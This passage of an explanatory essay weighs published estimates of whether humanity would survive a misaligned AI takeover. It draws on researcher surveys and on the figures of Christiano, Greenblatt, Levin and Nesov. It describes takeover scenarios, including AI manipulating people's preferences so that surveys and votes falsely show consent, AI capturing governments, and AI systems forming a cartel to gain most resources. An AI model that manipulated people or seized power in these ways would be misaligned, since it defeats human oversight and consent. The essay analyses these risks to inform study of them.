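Surveys of whole societies would have the same problem. Suppose 90 percent of people in a good society say they are satisfied, compared with 30 percent in a bad one. A survey could easily distinguish the two societies, but not if an AI could raise the figure to 90 percent in both. The ten billion people might really be well off, but asking them would not show whether they were.

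Human survivors might vote every year on whether to keep the AI in charge, and always choose to keep it. If the AI had shaped what they wanted and knew, those votes would be poor evidence that they had consented.

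## How likely these outcomes are

Most published estimates of AI risk don't show how likely people are to survive under misaligned AI. Many combine extinction and severe disempowerment in one number. Suppose two researchers both put the combined risk at 10 percent, but one attributes 9 points of it to extinction and the other attributes only 1. They would give the same survey answer, although the second considers survival without control nine times as likely as the first does.

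Other estimates cover only extinction. Geoffrey Hinton said in September 2026 that a 10 percent risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the risk at 10 percent or more in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put it above 10 percent for the next decade alone, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026).

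An estimate for extinction can't be subtracted from a combined estimate for extinction and severe disempowerment if the two come from different people. The median AI researcher puts the combined probability at about 5 percent, while Hinton puts extinction alone at 10 percent, so subtracting would give disempowerment a probability of about minus 5 percent.

Summaries of this research can add to the confusion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general. It then describes a survey's mean estimate of 14.4 percent as the risk of extinction within 100 years, although the survey question also covered disempowerment.

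### Surveys of AI researchers

The newest published results from the main survey of AI researchers date from October 2023. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, ran another round in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 round of a survey of people who had published at six leading AI venues. The researchers invited about 20,000 people, and 2,778 took part. They asked some participants how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. The mean is much higher than the median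 because a minority gave very high numbers.

Other participants received one of two similar questions, including one limited to the next 100 years. The median answer to each of the three versions was 5 or 10 percent. All participants also estimated the chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of participants put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more.

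The word "similarly" might also lead a researcher who thinks a comfortable life under misaligned AI is much less bad than death to leave that outcome out of their answer. The combined figure is therefore not even an upper limit on the chance that humans survive without control.

The 5 percent median doesn't seem to result from worried researchers being more likely to respond. The invitation didn't mention risk, and participants who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median. But only 15 percent of those invited took part, and Grace and colleagues caution that AI researchers may not be good at forecasting. The answers are also three years old. At the time, participants' combined forecast was a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

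People who choose to attend events about AI risk give much higher estimates. In a February 2026 survey before a summit on existential risk, 59 attendees gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 percent among the audience at a Harvard event, who answered before the event and were asked a question worded slightly differently from the one Grace and colleagues used.

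Comments from the summit survey show that a combined figure for extinction and disempowerment can obscure differences in what respondents expect and how they define disempowerment. One attendee put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought the resulting future might not be bad. Another would not call an outcome disempowerment if what people want on reflection still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone.

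Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models to estimate this risk. The median estimate was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models gave estimates between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. In 88 percent of answers about the most likely cause, the cause given was loss of control over AI. The models' estimates vary far less than researchers' do, but this is weak evidence about the risk because the training data probably included earlier surveys, and 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

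### Forecasters and the last survivors

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported on in 2023, brought together experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). According to Kauk, the two groups' estimates differed by a factor of about ten. Individuals disagreed far more. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90 percent of estimates for extinction caused by AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent.

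A common argument for a low figure is that the last scattered groups of people would be very hard to kill. Some live on remote islands, in polar stations or deep in forests, and a pandemic or a war might never reach them. Suppose there are 100 such groups and each has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is only

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If a single cause determines whether every group of people survives, the chance that all of them die could be close to 99 percent. The argument that some would survive is therefore strong for a pandemic that spreads from person to person, but much weaker for an industrial expansion that heats the whole planet. An AI that stayed in power could also spend centuries looking for survivors.

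Even where the argument works, it supports the survival of only a tiny fraction of humanity. If each group had 100 members, 10,000 people would be left, and more than 99.999 percent of humanity would be dead. A forecaster who gives extinction a very low probability for this reason can still expect few people to survive a takeover.

### Estimates that separate the outcomes

Christiano published more detailed estimates in 2023, and *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces them. He uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete, and "most humans" to mean more than half.

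| Outcome | Chance | How it adds up |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from AI that people build, 7% from AI that those systems go on to build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% from takeover, 9% from other causes, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from takeover, 9% from the other deaths, 15% from other mistakes |

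These numbers imply about an 11 percent chance of a takeover that at least half of humanity survives (22 − 11). The figure is approximate because it counts takeovers at any time but only deaths within ten years, though Christiano thought almost all of the takeover risk fell within the same ten years.

The 15 percent for other mistakes covers futures in which people drive themselves crazy, create a permanent dystopia or make unwise commitments. In some of these futures, people might also survive without control, but they could make all of these mistakes with perfectly obedient AI. Christiano's estimates therefore imply an 11 to 26 percent chance, probably nearer 11, that misaligned AI rules and most people live.

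He warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously, saying they had "0.5 significant figures" and that he might answer 33 percent one day and 66 percent the next. The takeover estimate may also be out of date, since Semafor quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Other people divide the danger differently. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave a 12 percent chance of doom on a podcast and at least a 9 percent chance of extinction by 2050, so extinction by 2050 makes up at least three-quarters of the doom he expects. One commenter on Christiano's estimates thought this proportion was much too high, and gave 60 percent for doom but only 10 percent for extinction by 2050. The other 50 percentage points could include later extinctions as well as futures in which people survive.

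Levin, who expects either few deaths or nearly total extermination, gives three probabilities:

- 29 percent for extinction, or a tiny fraction of humanity living on in something like a zoo
- 8 percent for a superintelligence that kills between 1 and 99 percent of people
- 63 percent for one that kills less than 1 percent

Levin's figure of about 89 percent expected deaths given a takeover follows if the first two outcomes are the takeovers, nearly everyone dies in the first, and half of humanity dies on average in the second:

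(0.29 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.5) / (0.29 + 0.08) ≈ 0.89.

Changing the guess of one half to 20 or 80 percent moves the result only to 83 or 96 percent. The result depends much more on the assumption that there is no chance of a takeover that kills hardly anyone. If 20 of the 63 points were takeovers of that kind, expected deaths would fall to about 58 percent (0.33 / 0.57). Levin's first category also combines extinction with life in a reserve, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a remnant of humanity is to survive in captivity.

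### A rough combined estimate

Greenblatt has given the two numbers needed for a simple estimate. He puts the chance of a misaligned AI takeover at around 40 percent, and his 25 percent chance of extinction after one leaves a 75 percent chance that somebody survives. Multiplying them gives

0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30,

or a 30 percent chance that people live on after a takeover.

The 30 percent figure includes outcomes with only a handful of survivors, so a world with 500 people in a reserve contributes as much to it as one in which 8 billion go on living in their homes. Greenblatt's estimate of average deaths is more informative about any one person's chances. He expects about half of humanity to die in a takeover, so someone picked at random would have roughly a 20 percent chance of dying in one and a 20 percent chance of living through one.

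The calculation also leaves out gradual disempowerment. Greenblatt counts something as a takeover only if AI systems gain their resources mostly by illegitimate means, such as capturing a government in ways its citizens would strongly object to if they understood. But companies might knowingly employ misaligned AI systems and pay them wages, and the systems might form a cartel to keep their wages high and eventually own nearly everything. Greenblatt would not call this a takeover, even though people would have survived without control.

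To include such cases, let t be the chance of a takeover and s the chance that people survive one. Let g be the chance that, if there is no takeover, misaligned AI still ends up with most of the power while people live on. Then

chance of survival without control = ts + (1 − t)g.

With Greenblatt's values for t and s, the total is 36 percent if g is 10 percent and 60 percent if g is 50 percent. He expects g to be low but agrees that such an outcome is possible. Nesov counts people as disempowered however the AI systems came to own nearly everything. He told Greenblatt that extinction had a 15 to 30 percent chance and that permanent disempowerment made up perhaps 90 percent of the rest. That puts permanent disempowerment at about 63 to 77 percent, more than twice the 30 percent from the simple calculation. If Nesov is right, the cases the calculation omits could matter more than those it includes.

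### What history can add

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, which is a set of past events similar to the one they want to predict. To predict whether a flight will be late, they might start with how often that route has had delays. Superhuman AI has no such record, so Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects looser comparisons, including the effect of humans on other species, inventions that once looked threatening, the power of governments and companies, and defects in cars and medicines.

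These comparisons put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03 to 4 percent. They also suggest AI would control between 5 and 60 percent of the resources now available to humans, with averages from about 16 to 26 percent. Freitas-Groff regards the gap between the two results as the most distinctive finding. If history is any guide, AI is much more likely to gain great power than to kill everyone.

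That gives some reason to expect people to survive, but it doesn't show that they would lose control. An expected share of 20 percent could mean that AI is certain to control a fifth of all resources, leaving people with most of them, or that there is a one in five chance that AI controls everything. The share also includes resources that AI systems manage as people want them to, so the comparisons can't show how likely the systems are to be misaligned.

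The results also depend on how one counts. No invention has yet killed everyone, but the true risk per invention is presumably above zero. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical method, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, under which n threatening inventions without an extinction imply that the next one has a chance of

0.5 / (n + 1)

of causing one. Someone who counts seven broad categories of invention gets about 6 percent, while someone who counts 80 separate inventions gets 0.6 percent. Freitas-Groff's own figures run from 0.61 to 6.33 percent. The formula also needs a starting assumption because nobody could have recorded a human extinction.

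Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", in which each side replies to the other's comparison with one it prefers. Optimists can point to all the inventions that did no lasting harm, and pessimists to the large animals that died out soon after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff answers that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that it helps to see which ones a high or low estimate must rely on. For example, people who give more weight to what humans did to other animals should worry more about AI.

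Reference classes seem a reasonable starting point for estimating the chance of extinction. They are a useful check on estimates as extreme as one in a billion or near certainty. But they are little help in judging whether a misaligned AI would want to spare people, since cars and medicines have no preferences and our treatment of animals is only one case.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Greenblatt's estimates imply a 30 percent chance that AI takes over and at least one person survives, while Christiano's imply about an 11 percent chance that AI takes over and at least half of humanity survives. If Christiano had used Greenblatt's easier standard and shared his estimate of a 75 percent chance that someone survives a takeover, his figure would have been 16.5 percent. The rest of the gap comes from their different estimates of how likely a takeover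 is.

Estimates of the risk of an AI takeover vary widely. One writer on existential risk puts the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6 percent. Christiano's estimate of 22 percent assumes that people will try to prevent a takeover. He put the risk from the AI systems that people build at 15 percent if they make realistic efforts to prevent one, and at about 50 percent if they make none. Forecasters who agree about the technology could therefore give different estimates because they expect governments and companies to respond differently.

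The other main input is the chance that an AI has at least a small motivation to spare people. The table below multiplies three estimates of the risk from misaligned AI by the chance of survival in the simplified version of Greenblatt's model:

| Chance of at least a small motivation | 2.6% chance of takeover | 22% chance of takeover | 40% chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 2% | 17% | 31% |
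| 50% | 1% | 10% | 18% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 2% | 4% |

The chance that a takeover happens and people survive it ranges from 0.2 to 31 percent, even before counting any gradual loss of control. Low estimates can come from expecting people to keep control (top left corner) or from expecting a takeover to kill almost everyone (bottom right).

The chance of an AI takeover and the chance that people survive one are probably not independent. If developers became better at making AI care about people, takeovers would become less likely, but those that still happened might mostly involve the systems that cared least. Progress on alignment could therefore lower the chance that people lose control but survive, because they would be less likely to lose control and less likely to survive if they did.
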